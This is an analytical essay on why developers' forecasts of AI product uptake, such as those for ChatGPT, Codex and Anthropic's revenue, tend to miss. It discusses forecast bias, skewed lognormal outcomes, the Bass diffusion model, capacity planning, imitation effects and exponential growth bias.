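The survey shows that newer products are harder to forecast, but an accuracy percentage doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. If accuracy means 100% minus the percentage error, as it usually does, a score of 40% could mean a forecast of either 40 or 160 for a product that sold 100. Either error would be much smaller than the one for ChatGPT. The sample was small, with 29 answers for the cheaper versions of existing products, and the managers were reporting on their own companies. *The State of New-Product Forecasting* (Kahn and Chase, 2018) surveyed 100 companies and still found forecasts of new products to be a problem.

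Tyzoon Tyebjee, another marketing researcher, explained in 1987 why such forecasts might be too high. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) describes two of the biases he identified. Managers competing for money may deliberately exaggerate a product's prospects, which he called advocacy bias. People who have worked on a product may also honestly expect too much of it, because they want it to succeed and notice the evidence that it will. Kahn likewise writes in *Identifying the Biases in New Product Forecasting* that managers tend to raise a forecast to get a product approved.

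These are reasons to expect optimism, but they don't measure it. Armstrong, Brodie and McIntyre (1987), in *Forecasting Methods for Marketing*, cited Tyebjee for the sources of the bias and a 1967 study by Donald Tull for its size, and added that researchers knew little about how such biases affect marketing forecasts. Goodwin and colleagues later cited studies of established products in which managers who adjusted a statistical forecast by hand were consistently too optimistic. In management simulations, *Behavioral Reasons for New Product Failure* found that overconfident players were more likely to overestimate sales.

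Even a company with unbiased forecasts can look optimistic, because nobody sees how the products it rejected would have sold. Suppose it has 100 product ideas, each of which would sell 10,000 units, and its analysts forecast 5,000 for half of them and 15,000 for the rest. The average forecast is right. But the company launches only the 50 products with the high forecasts, so every forecast that anyone can check is 50% too high. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* calls this effect the Survivor's Curse.

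*The Forecaster's Dilemma* also describes a pressure to forecast too low, which it calls Prophet's Fear. Everyone can see the loss when an analyst's high forecast leads to a failed launch, but nobody finds out when a low forecast stops a product that would have succeeded. The two effects can cancel out, so the forecasts for launched products may look accurate even though the analysts were too pessimistic across all the products they considered.

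Overall, the studies suggest that forecasts tend to be too high, but they mostly concern products that needed a high forecast to get funding. ChatGPT did not need one, because OpenAI already had the model and released it as a research preview. Its staff had little reason to exaggerate demand, and the company would probably have gone ahead even if it had expected few users. Advocacy bias and the Survivor's Curse should both be weaker for such a launch. They may matter more when a company has to justify a new data center, as Iridium had to justify its satellites.

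### Error, bias and calibration

Forecasts are biased if their errors, the gaps between forecast and outcome, tend to go in the same direction. A single launch can show an error, but identifying a bias requires many forecasts.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. If they give each of 100 releases a 10% chance of passing a million users, about ten of them will. A forecaster who guesses too high as often as too low is unbiased, but is still badly calibrated if their ranges are always too narrow. Such a forecaster is overconfident, and outcomes will often fall above or below the range they gave.

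Companies rarely record enough to check whether their forecasts err low as a rule. Goodwin and colleagues write that forecasters of new products should ideally give a probability for each level of demand, but that this is "rarely, if ever, done". Most forecasters publish a single number. If a company forecasts 50,000 users and gets a million, that number doesn't show whether its staff thought a million was impossible or gave it a 5% chance.

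Niantic's worst case for Pokémon GO was traffic of five times its target, and actual traffic reached 50 times the target. Suppose the target was Niantic's middle estimate and it gave traffic a one-in-20 chance of exceeding the worst case. If ratios of traffic to target followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of traffic reaching 50 times the target would have been about one in 30,000. Niantic's range therefore looks much too narrow. But Pokémon GO is famous because it did so well, and anyone who searches thousands of games for the most surprising success will find a very unlikely outcome even if the forecasters were calibrated.

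### How an unbiased forecast can be twenty times too low

Uptake can vary enormously because the factors behind it multiply together. If twice as many people as expected hear about a release, twice the expected share of them try it, and each user brings in twice as many others as expected, the release will have at least eight times the expected number of users. When many independent factors multiply, the outcomes tend to follow a lognormal distribution. Their logarithms form a bell curve, but the outcomes are skewed, with many small releases and a few enormous ones.

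Suppose the number of users that AI releases get in their first week follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 50,000 and a log standard deviation of 2. The log standard deviation measures how spread out the outcomes are. With a value of 2, about two thirds of releases get between 6,800 and 369,000 users, which is a factor of 7.4 below or above the median. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to work out how often large misses would happen:

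- Mean = 50,000 × e^(2²/2) = 50,000 × e² ≈ 369,000 users.
- A million users is 20 times the median, or ln(20) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations above it on the logarithmic scale.
- The chance of being at least that far above the median is about 6.7%, or one in 15.

A forecaster who knows this distribution perfectly and always states the median will predict 50,000 users for every release. Half of the releases will get more and half will get fewer, so the forecasts are unbiased in that sense. Yet one release in 15 will get at least 20 times as many users as predicted, and most of the staff guesses for ChatGPT were off by roughly that factor.

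If the forecaster instead stated the mean, 369,000, the forecast would be too high for about five releases out of six, but the total for a large number of releases would be about right. The mean is therefore optimistic if forecasts are judged by how often they are too high, but accurate if they are judged by total users. The median is unbiased by the first measure and far too low by the second. People who argue about whether developers underestimate use need to say which number they think a developer should predict.

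The chance of a twentyfold miss depends heavily on the log standard deviation. The median in each row of this table is 50,000 users:

| Log standard deviation | Mean | Chance of passing 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,000 | 1 in 730 |
| 1.5 | 154,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 2 | 369,000 | 1 in 15 |
| 2.5 | 1.14 million | 1 in 9 |

A release like ChatGPT is strong evidence that the forecast was too low if uptake varies as little as in the first row, but it is hardly surprising if uptake varies as much as in the last. Nobody can tell which row is closest to reality from the hits alone, because the log standard deviation also depends on how widely all the other releases were used.

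### How hits distort the record

Suppose a forecaster predicts 50,000 users for each of 150 releases, and the actual numbers are spread around that median with a log standard deviation of 2. About ten releases would pass a million users and another ten would get fewer than 2,500, so the forecast would be wrong by a factor of at least 20 for both groups. But the forecast for a flop is at most 50,000 users too high, while the forecast for a hit is at least 950,000 too low. Journalists write about the hits. If only those become famous, the public record will consist of about ten forecasts that were at least 20 times too low, even though the forecaster made no systematic mistake.

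The ten hits would also account for nearly 70% of all users, and almost all users would be using a product that had done better than its median forecast. Most people's experience of new technology comes from products that they and their friends use, so they might naturally think that companies always underestimate demand.

Some failures become famous, usually because they cost a lot. Iridium left 66 satellites in orbit and a large bankruptcy case, and government safety agencies keep records of Segway recalls. A chatbot that attracts 2,000 users leaves almost no trace, especially if its developer already had the model and can use the computers for something else. The historical record may therefore include too many overestimates for expensive hardware and too many underestimates for AI launches.

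The same kind of selection affects the reputations of forecasters. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* used a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from The Wall Street Journal to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who often makes extreme predictions will eventually get one right, while a careful forecaster will rarely make one. The person at OpenAI who suggested a million users for ChatGPT may have understood the product better than anyone else, or may just tend to guess high. That person's guesses for other launches would help show which explanation is right.

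### Data that would separate bias from skew

To find out whether AI developers underestimate use, researchers would need a list of every release, including the forgotten ones, and the developer's written forecast for each from before launch. They could then count how many releases were used more than forecast.

If a list had 40 releases and the forecasts were unbiased medians, about 20 of the outcomes should be higher than forecast. Skew alone would not change that count, even if a few outcomes were enormously higher. If 28 or more were higher, that would be good evidence of a low bias, because unbiased forecasts would produce such a result by chance only about once in 120 lists. This calculation assumes that the releases are independent. If they all came out during one boom, a single surprise could push most of them above their forecasts, as probably happened with mobile phones. The list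 should therefore cover several years and many companies.

Each forecast would also have to include a range. For example, a developer could give each release a user count that it thinks the release has a 10% chance of exceeding. About four out of 40 releases should exceed their counts. If ten did, but only about half of the 40 exceeded their median forecasts, the developer would be overconfident about the range rather than biased toward low numbers.

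Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, compared initial forecasts with outcomes for 144 projects in five commercial laboratories. Even the most accurate initial forecasts of cost explained only 25% of the variation in actual costs. A similar study of AI releases would need the same mix of successes, failures and ordinary projects, and a record of whether each forecast was a staff guess, a sales target or a capacity plan.

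Cancelled releases would still be missing, since they have no outcome to compare with the forecast. If low forecasts led to the cancellations, the remaining forecasts would look too high because of the Survivor's Curse. A developer could reduce this problem by launching a few products despite low forecasts, preferably chosen at random, and comparing their use with the forecasts.

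## How developers forecast use before a release

AI companies publish very little about how they forecast use. Amodei disclosed the range of Anthropic's plan for 2026 but didn't explain how the company arrived at it. The methods are better known, since companies that sell other products have used most of them for decades, but all of them depend on information that is scarce before a launch.

### Staff guesses, waitlists and small trials

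The quickest method is to ask the staff, who know the product but are unusual users. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed OpenAI's records of its Codex agent and found that nearly everyone at the company used it, while use elsewhere was lower and more uneven. Employees who judged demand by their own office would have expected too many users.

They might also have looked for users in the wrong groups. OpenAI designed Codex for software developers, but its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it grew fastest among people who weren't developers. Use per person changed quickly even inside the company, so a survey of the staff's habits would have been out of date within months. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens a month with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025,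 and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many.

A waitlist provides evidence from outside the company. Suppose 200,000 people sign up, the developer lets in 2,000 of them at random, and 600 become weekly users. At that rate, the whole list should produce about 60,000 weekly users. But the developer still doesn't know how many people who never joined the list will use the release. If those 60,000 turn out to be only 5% of all weekly users, the release will have 1.2 million.

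A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how often people return to a product. Five of the 50 friends and family members who tried the ChatGPT prototype used it daily. Even if those 50 had been a random sample of the public, that result would have been consistent with a true share of 3% to 22%. A larger trial would narrow that range, but developers would still learn little about word of mouth, because the people testers tell about the product can't try it yet.

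### Comparison with earlier products

A developer can also look up how many users similar releases got. Suppose the five most similar ones had 5,000, 20,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 2 million users in their first week. The median is 50,000 and the mean is 455,000. If the developer leaves out the largest as a fluke, the median falls to 35,000 and the mean to about 69,000. Deciding which releases are similar can therefore affect the forecast more than any later calculation.

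The list also gives little information about extreme outcomes. If the new release is no different in kind from the five listed, it has a one-in-six chance of having more users than any of them, and the list doesn't show how many more. A developer could still report the full range instead of only the middle, which would at least make clear that 2 million users is a realistic possibility.

### The Bass model

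In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a formula for how a new product spreads, and forecasters still use it. Some people adopt a product on their own, perhaps after reading about it, and others do so because people around them already have it. The formula combines the two:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

- N is the number of people who have adopted the product by time t.
- dN/dt is the number of new adopters per unit of time, such as a week.
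- m is the final market, meaning everyone who will ever adopt the product.
- m − N is the number of those people who have not adopted it yet.
- p, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which they adopt it on their own.
- q, the coefficient of imitation, measures how strongly existing adopters influence them.
- N/m is the share of the final market that has already adopted, so qN/m is the extra rate of adoption that comes from imitation.

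With values for p, q and m, a developer can calculate the whole course of uptake, which typically speeds up, peaks and then slows as the product runs out of new people. Before a launch, the developer has to take these values from earlier products or from surveys. The first weeks of real data help less than one might expect. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

dN/dt = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

While N is small compared with m, the last term is close to zero, so a graph of new users against total users is almost a straight line that starts at pm and has a slope of q − p. The developer can measure the starting point and the slope, but can't determine p, q and m from them because many combinations give the same line. To distinguish between those combinations, the developer would need the last term, which is still too small to measure.

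For example, suppose pm is 10,000 users a week and q − p is 0.2 a week. The final market could be 10 million people, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.201, or 100 million, with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.2001.

| Users so far | New users a week if m is 10 million | New users a week if m is 100 million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29,800 | 29,980 | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 189,900 | 208,000 | 10% |
| 5 million | 507,500 | 960,000 | 89% |

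The product would reach 100,000 users in five to six weeks and a million in about 15 weeks. Even at a million, a school holiday or a popular news story could hide the difference between the two markets.

Ordinary noise can also make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose a holiday cuts the number of new users by 10%, from 30,000 to 27,000, in the week when the product has 100,000 users. An analyst who mistakes this for the first sign of saturation will calculate a final market of about 710,000, whether the real one is 10 million or 100 million. If publicity had instead raised the number by 10%, the same calculation would give a negative q/m, which is impossible, so the analyst would probably discard it. Analysts who discard the impossible estimates but keep the low ones will tend to underestimate the market.

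In 1997, Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien found that such estimates of market size tend to be too low, and are often close to the number of people who had already adopted the product when the data ended. A developer that updates its forecast this way during a boom could keep predicting that growth is about to level off.

The Bass model also counts each adopter only once, so it doesn't cover people who leave or how many requests each user sends. It treats the number of potential users, m, as fixed, although a chatbot that becomes good at programming gains a new group of them. According to *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such models fit poorly when a few releases get most of the attention or a website suddenly promotes a product.

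### A forecast for open language models

Zhou and colleagues built an alternative that can make a forecast before a product has any data of its own. They tested it on open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Their program starts with a model's publisher, its size, and whether users must accept terms before downloading it. It then finds models with similar descriptions and bases its forecast on how their popularity rose and fell. Once the new model has a few days of data, the program includes those too. For each forecast in this test, it produced 100 possible futures, and the spread among them shows how uncertain the forecast is.

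The measure of adoption was the number of new likes a model received each day on the site. Likes are a weak proxy for use, just as downloads are, because someone can like a model without running it.

Zhou and colleagues compared their program with four other methods. They gave each method five days of data and had it forecast the next five. They measured daily errors on a logarithmic scale. The table shows these errors converted into the factor by which a typical forecast was too high or too low.

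| Method | Typical daily error | Error in total likes over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' program | Factor of 1.5 | 180 |
| Combination of curves from earlier products | Factor of 1.6 | 220 |
| Quantile regression forest, a machine-learning method | Factor of 1.6 | 240 |
| Bayesian model that updates as data arrive | Factor of 1.7 | 260 |
| Bass model | Factor of 1.8 | 300 |

The program did best on every measure, but the table doesn't show how well it works before a launch, because every method had already been given five days of data. For forecasts with no data, Zhou and colleagues present example curves, which have a wider range of likely outcomes. Expected popularity is higher for models from well-known organizations, and lower and less certain for models that require users to accept terms.

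Even the forecasts made with "no data" aren't quite the same as forecasts made before release. The test covered 24 periods when a model was on Hugging Face's list of trending models. These came from only 12 models, so at least half must have begun after the model's launch period, when many people already knew about it. All 12 models had also been popular enough to trend, including well-known releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Meta's Llama. The test therefore can't show whether the program would identify a future hit among thousands of models that nobody notices.

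Zhou and colleagues found that removing the information about similar models raised the average error by 13%, while removing the three descriptive facts raised it by only 5%. This may be their most useful finding for developers, although the program chose its comparisons from the other models in the sample, and a developer can use only models that came out earlier.

They also tested the program on weekly orders for 86 Intel processors. For forecasts one to eight weeks ahead, its average error was about 14,500 processors a week, compared with 17,200 for the next-best method and 30,800 for the Bass model. Even the program's error was about a third of average weekly orders, which were about 43,000. To make the processors comparable, the researchers had divided each one's sales by its highest weekly figure, which nobody knows before a launch. The results may therefore be better evidence that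 the program can predict the shape of a sales curve than its height.

### Better models and more use

Before a release, a developer usually knows how well its model scores on benchmarks, or tests of ability. If higher scores reliably led to more use, they could partly replace the missing data on demand.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examined whether the company's business customers shifted more of their use to frontier models, its most capable ones, in departments where AI had improved most at the work. Mokski and Sarkar measured GPT-5.6's improvement at the work of 19 departments, such as engineering and sales, using GDPval, a benchmark of self-contained professional tasks. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.34 between these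 gains and the growth in frontier models' share of each department's use.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in growth among departments that benchmark gains account for, which is about 12% (0.34² ≈ 0.12). That estimate is uncertain because there are only 19 departments. If there were no real relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time.

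According to the report, benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but don't capture everything that affects it. They may be more useful for predicting where use will grow than for predicting total use. If a new model doubled the use of frontier models in nearly every department, regardless of the benchmark gain in each, the correlation between benchmark gains and growth in use would be close to zero despite the large increase in use.

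Growth in the use of frontier models can also mislead developers about total use. Between April 20 and November 22, 2026, weekly requests to these models per active business user rose 3.5-fold, but requests to all models rose only 1.4-fold. Frontier models' share of requests therefore grew 2.5-fold. A developer that expected all requests to grow as fast as frontier requests would have forecast 2.5 times the actual number. It might still have run short of server capacity, because large reasoning models often need more computing per request.

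The study covers only people whose employers already had a ChatGPT business plan, so it can't show whether a better model attracts new customers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey of American workers to compare actual use with exposure scores, which estimate how suitable a job or task is for AI. The scores explained some, but far from all, of the variation in use. In most occupations and tasks that involved AI, fewer than half of the workers used it. People who do much the same work have access to similar models, so the models' abilities can't explain why only some of them use AI.

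Among the general public, the link between ability and use may be weaker still. The Information reported that, according to one OpenAI employee, use of ChatGPT had surged after every big upgrade in earlier years. But several employees said that in the year before the article, smarter models didn't seem to matter to most users, even though ChatGPT kept gaining people. These are impressions, not measurements, and they don't necessarily conflict with the results for businesses. An engineer may notice when a model can solve a harder problem, but someone who wants a recipe was probably already getting a good answer. So a higher benchmark score could be a reason to expect more use of Codex but not of ChatGPT's free version.

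### Capacity planning and Anthropic's prospectus

A developer uses its forecast to decide how many chips to order. Suppose it expects 10 million weekly users who each send 50 requests of 2,000 tokens. That makes a trillion tokens a week, or an average of 1.65 million a second. If traffic at the busiest time is twice the average and each chip can process 1,000 tokens a second, the developer needs about 3,300 chips. But if the number of users, requests per user, tokens per request and the ratio of peak to average traffic are each 20% higher than expected, it needs about 6,900, more than twice as many.

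The cost of serving customers can change just as much. In a Fortune article on Anthropic's prospectus, Kahn reports that the company's revenue rose 1,300% (to 14 times its earlier level) between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of processing customers' tokens rose only 135% (to less than 2.4 times). A planner who forecast revenue perfectly but assumed that costs would rise at the same rate would have budgeted nearly six times the actual cost.

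Developers also have to order computers long before they know the demand. Anthropic has committed between $125 billion and $150 billion to capacity that starts in 2028 or later, according to Forlini. Over several years, small differences in expected growth produce very different forecasts. If one analyst expects use to grow by 50% a year and another expects it to double every year, the second forecast is a third higher after one year but more than four times as high after five.

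Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, includes warnings about this risk. Kahn quotes the company as saying that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, but that it expects its growth rate to fluctuate and to fall over time. These statements are about revenue rather than users or requests, and they don't include a number for the slowdown that anyone could later compare with the outcome.

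Anthropic's recent figures show why it would be reluctant to give a forecast. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the prospectus, reports that quarterly revenue rose from $376 million in early 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about a doubling every quarter. Revenue then grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. A forecast of another doubling would have been $23.2 billion, which is 38% too high.

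A forecast made in the summer may also have been too low. Anthropic had told investors that its revenue run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July, and FutureSearch, an outside forecaster, puts the actual figure at $65 billion. That figure is about 1.9 times the top of the company's original plan for that date, up from about 1.7 times in March.

FutureSearch has published a forecast of Anthropic's run rate in May 2027, with a median of $128 billion and a 10th-to-90th percentile range. If the forecaster is calibrated, outcomes should fall inside such ranges about 80% of the time, which readers can eventually check.

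Because long-range forecasts are unreliable, developers also need ways to adjust after a launch. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times what it spent on processing customers' tokens. It could use some of those research computers to serve customers during a surge, though this would slow its research. Forlini reports that the company has built software to divide its work among different types of chips and cloud providers, which should make such changes easier. It also made several deals between May and October for computers owned by SpaceX. A developer can only make such deals if another company has spare capacity.

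Anthropic can also reduce its dependence on forecasts by getting customers to commit in advance. Kahn reports that the company increasingly offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending and no right to cancel. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come. By October it had committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, more than 40 times as much.

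## Why a developer's forecast can be too low

Most of OpenAI's staff guessed too low for ChatGPT, and Anthropic grew faster than the top of the range it had planned for. Scarce data doesn't explain why both forecasts were too low, because it can just as easily make a forecast too high. There are at least five possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions. For example, if staff undervalue products they know too well, their forecasts should improve with practice, but if uptake depends mostly on luck, practice won't help much.

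### Staff who know the model too well

People who work with a model every day get used to what it can do, so they may judge a release by how new it is to them. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been out for months. Andrew Mayne, who hosted OpenAI's (2025) podcast episode about the launch, remembers attending a meeting about the planned "research preview". He said evaluations showed about the same abilities as before, and the new interface mainly meant people "didn't have to prompt as much". That was a small improvement for staff who already knew how to write prompts, but it made the model usable for most other people for the first time.

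Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the same episode that people who build models get used to them so quickly that they struggle to see them as an outsider would. He also recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, asked the model ten tough questions the night before the launch and got acceptable answers to perhaps five. This was probably a poor test of demand, because few people ask a chatbot such hard questions, and someone who wanted help with an awkward email would have been satisfied more often.

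Willison quotes several other OpenAI insiders from press interviews in early 2023. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" ChatGPT. The company had shelved the chatbot in fall 2022 to work on more specialized products, and changed its mind only in November. Sandhini Agarwal, an employee, said the staff work on the models so much that they forget how surprising the models can be to others. John Schulman, a co-founder, had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become mainstream.

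All of these people spoke after ChatGPT had succeeded. Staff may be just as unimpressed before a launch that fails, but journalists rarely ask the makers of failed products what they thought beforehand.

Familiarity with the model also can't explain why the staff kept underestimating ChatGPT after they had real data. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said he wondered on the first day whether the dashboard was broken. On the second day he thought it might be a local craze among Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he was sure it would die off. Mayne remembers Altman telling the company's Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that interest would die down. By then the staff could see that outsiders liked ChatGPT, but they didn't expect that enthusiasm to last.

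If developers' familiarity with their own technology were the main cause of low forecasts, a company's errors should shrink as it sees how the public reacts to more launches. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 was much closer to the actual number than its staff's guesses were in 2022. But that target could not have been ten times too low, because there aren't 10 billion people. Errors about an established product can shrink even if the company hasn't become better at forecasting.

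New products are a fairer test, and they kept surprising OpenAI. Its image generator was more popular than expected in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch. That September, use of its Codex agent had grown more than tenfold in a month, and the company had to find more GPUs in a hurry when it launched a new model, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI ships GPT-5 Codex model as coding agent usage grows 10x* (2025), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos. OpenAI didn't publish a forecast for either product, so we can't tell whether its staff had become better at forecasting. They may have been wrong by a factor of ten again or only by a factor of two.

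### Imitation and luck

Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT, and each one advertised the chatbot to people who had never heard of it. When people copy one another, small early differences in popularity can become very large.

Suppose two identical chatbots start with one user each, and every newcomer picks one with a probability equal to its share of existing users. If the first newcomer picks chatbot A, A has two thirds of the users, so the next newcomer has a two-thirds chance of picking it too. After many thousands of choices, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one chatbot will have at least nine times as many users as the other. If 10,000 people chose by tossing a coin instead, each chatbot would usually get between 4,900 and 5,100 of them.

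Because these chatbots are identical, even a forecaster who knew everything about them couldn't predict the winner. Watching the first users would help a lot, because once 100 people have chosen, each chatbot's share of users rarely changes by more than ten percentage points.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested the effect of imitation on real people. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in each world, so the experiment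 in effect released the same 48 songs eight times to the same kind of audience.

They did this twice, with 7,149 people in the first experiment and 7,192 in the second, according to Salganik's slides about the study. The first experiment displayed the songs in a grid in random order, while the second listed them from most to least downloaded, which made it much easier to see which songs were popular.

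In both experiments, all eight worlds had a bigger gap between popular and unpopular songs than the group that chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Salganik's slides describe these effects as modest in the first experiment, but they were larger in the second.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly in the other worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' success was also the hardest to predict when measured by market share. A developer could therefore be right that its product is excellent and still have little idea how many people will use it.

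Salganik and colleagues suggested that experts fail to predict hits because success in a market depends on more than what people already like. In their view, imitation limits how predictable success can be "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". They also expected imitation to be stronger outside their experiment, where people can talk to each other and read the news.

The Music Lab experiment measured how downloads were divided among 48 songs, but ChatGPT did not grow mainly by taking users from similar chatbots. Many of its users had never used a chatbot before. The experiment is therefore better evidence that nobody could have predicted which chatbot would take off than that nobody could have predicted the total demand for chatbots. A download is also a single decision, unlike continued use. Imitation may have helped OpenAI's Sora app reach a million downloads in five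 days, but it didn't keep people using it.

Imitation should therefore make outcomes more skewed without making low forecasts more common than high ones.

### Growth that multiplies

A product with 10,000 users that grows by 10% a week gains 1,000 users in its first week. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 1,000 a week will predict 62,000 users after a year. If growth stays at 10% a week, the product will have 1.42 million.

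Psychologists call this kind of mistake exponential growth bias. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published a well-known study of it in 1975. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in one experiment gave estimates less than half the correct answer, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give an example of such a problem. An index rises from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years, and the question is what it will be five years later. The index is multiplied by about 2.72, or e, each year, so the correct answer is 22,026. They describe people's answers in the 1975 study with the following formula:

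estimated yearly growth factor = α × e^(βb)

- b is the true growth exponent, which is 1 in this example.
- β is the share of that exponent that people take into account.
- α is a general tendency to guess high or low, and equals 1 if there is none.

For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would multiply the index by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and predict a value of about 400, which is 55 times too low.

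Students underestimated growth much less when Timmers and Wagenaar showed them numbers that shrank instead of growing, and about a quarter of them got the answers right. A developer could do something similar by tracking how long it takes to gain each additional million users. If that time falls from 16 days to eight and then four, the developer can more easily see that it may soon be two.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) found the same bias when they asked people about the spread of an infectious disease. They told some participants the daily growth rate and others how long cases took to double. The table shows the paper's results.

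| Speed of growth and description | Share of people who showed the bias | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Slow: doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| Fast: 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Fast: doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

When growth was fast, the median answer was 67 times too low among people given the daily rate, but only four times too low among those given the doubling time. Managers may therefore make worse guesses if their company reports growth as "26% a day" than if it reports the same growth as "doubling every three days".

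People made much smaller errors with real figures over a short period than in most of the laboratory questions. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* tried to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Growth has less time to compound over five days than over weeks or years.

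Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to avoid it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants who estimated case numbers thought other people would guess too low, but they still guessed too low themselves. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) reports that seeing more of the series doesn't help either. A product team that watches its dashboard for another week may therefore be no better at predicting future use.

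However, the correct answers in most of these experiments assume that growth never slows. Schonger and Sele point out that real growth eventually reaches limits, so a curve that levels off may be a better long-run model. Someone who has seen many trends fade has good reason to expect less growth than the formula predicts. On the third day, Turley guessed that ChatGPT would die off, and the same guess would have been right about most viral products, including the Sora app. Anthropic's 80-fold annual pace in early 2026 also slowed within months.

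The experiments also measured intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar gave the students 30 seconds for each series of numbers and told them not to use formulas. A developer's analysts can calculate growth with spreadsheets, although someone still has to choose the growth rate, so the bias should affect a quick guess in a meeting more than a formal capacity plan. It is also a weak explanation for the guesses OpenAI's staff made before ChatGPT's launch, when there was no growth to extrapolate. It could have contributed to Altman's remark at the party, when the company had several weeks of data.

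### New audiences and heavier use

Forecasts often start with a list of the people a product is for, so they can miss others who end up using it. The first version of Codex, released in April 2025, was a command-line coding tool, and a forecast that counted only programmers would have left out everyone else who later used Codex. According to OpenAI, the number of individual users who weren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, and the number with business accounts grew 189-fold.

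These multiples are so large partly because there were very few such users at the start. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June, and that about 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were "knowledge workers" in other fields. A forecast that left out this group but got the number of developers exactly right would have been only 20% too low. The error would soon have become larger, though, because this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers.

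Agents may have attracted the new users by letting them do programming work they couldn't have done alone. Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks with Claude Code nearly as often as software engineers did. A company that estimates demand for a programming tool by counting programmers will miss the users in other occupations.

OpenAI also sought these users. In March, Fortune (2026) described the company's strategy of taking Codex beyond programming, and Anthropic had already released a separate product, Claude Cowork, for tasks such as working with spreadsheets and email. Johnston and colleagues, all of whom worked for OpenAI or were paid by it, mark several of the company's decisions on their chart of Codex's growth, including new desktop apps, access for people on free and cheaper plans, and an update for knowledge work. A forecast from April 2025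 might have been accurate for the product OpenAI had at the time. Codex is an example of how an audience can change, but we can't use it to measure how wrong OpenAI was because the company never published such a forecast.

Use per person can be even harder to foresee. In the four weeks before June 11, 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex used Codex at all, but Codex produced 16.5% of the tokens that the two products generated for individuals. The average Codex user therefore got at least 16 times as many tokens from Codex alone as the average user got from both products. If another 1% of users started using Codex as heavily, total output would rise by about a sixth with no new customers. The rise could be smaller, because the keenest people may have started first.

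People also gave Codex bigger tasks over time. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier on a small sample of individual accounts to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. More than 10% of all Codex users also ran three or more agents at once at some point each week.

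Usage can shift suddenly. In January 2026, Codex accounted for almost none of the AI tokens that OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff used. Its share reached about 20% by early April, then rose to 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions. A forecast that extended the trend from the first three months would have been roughly 27% for early May.

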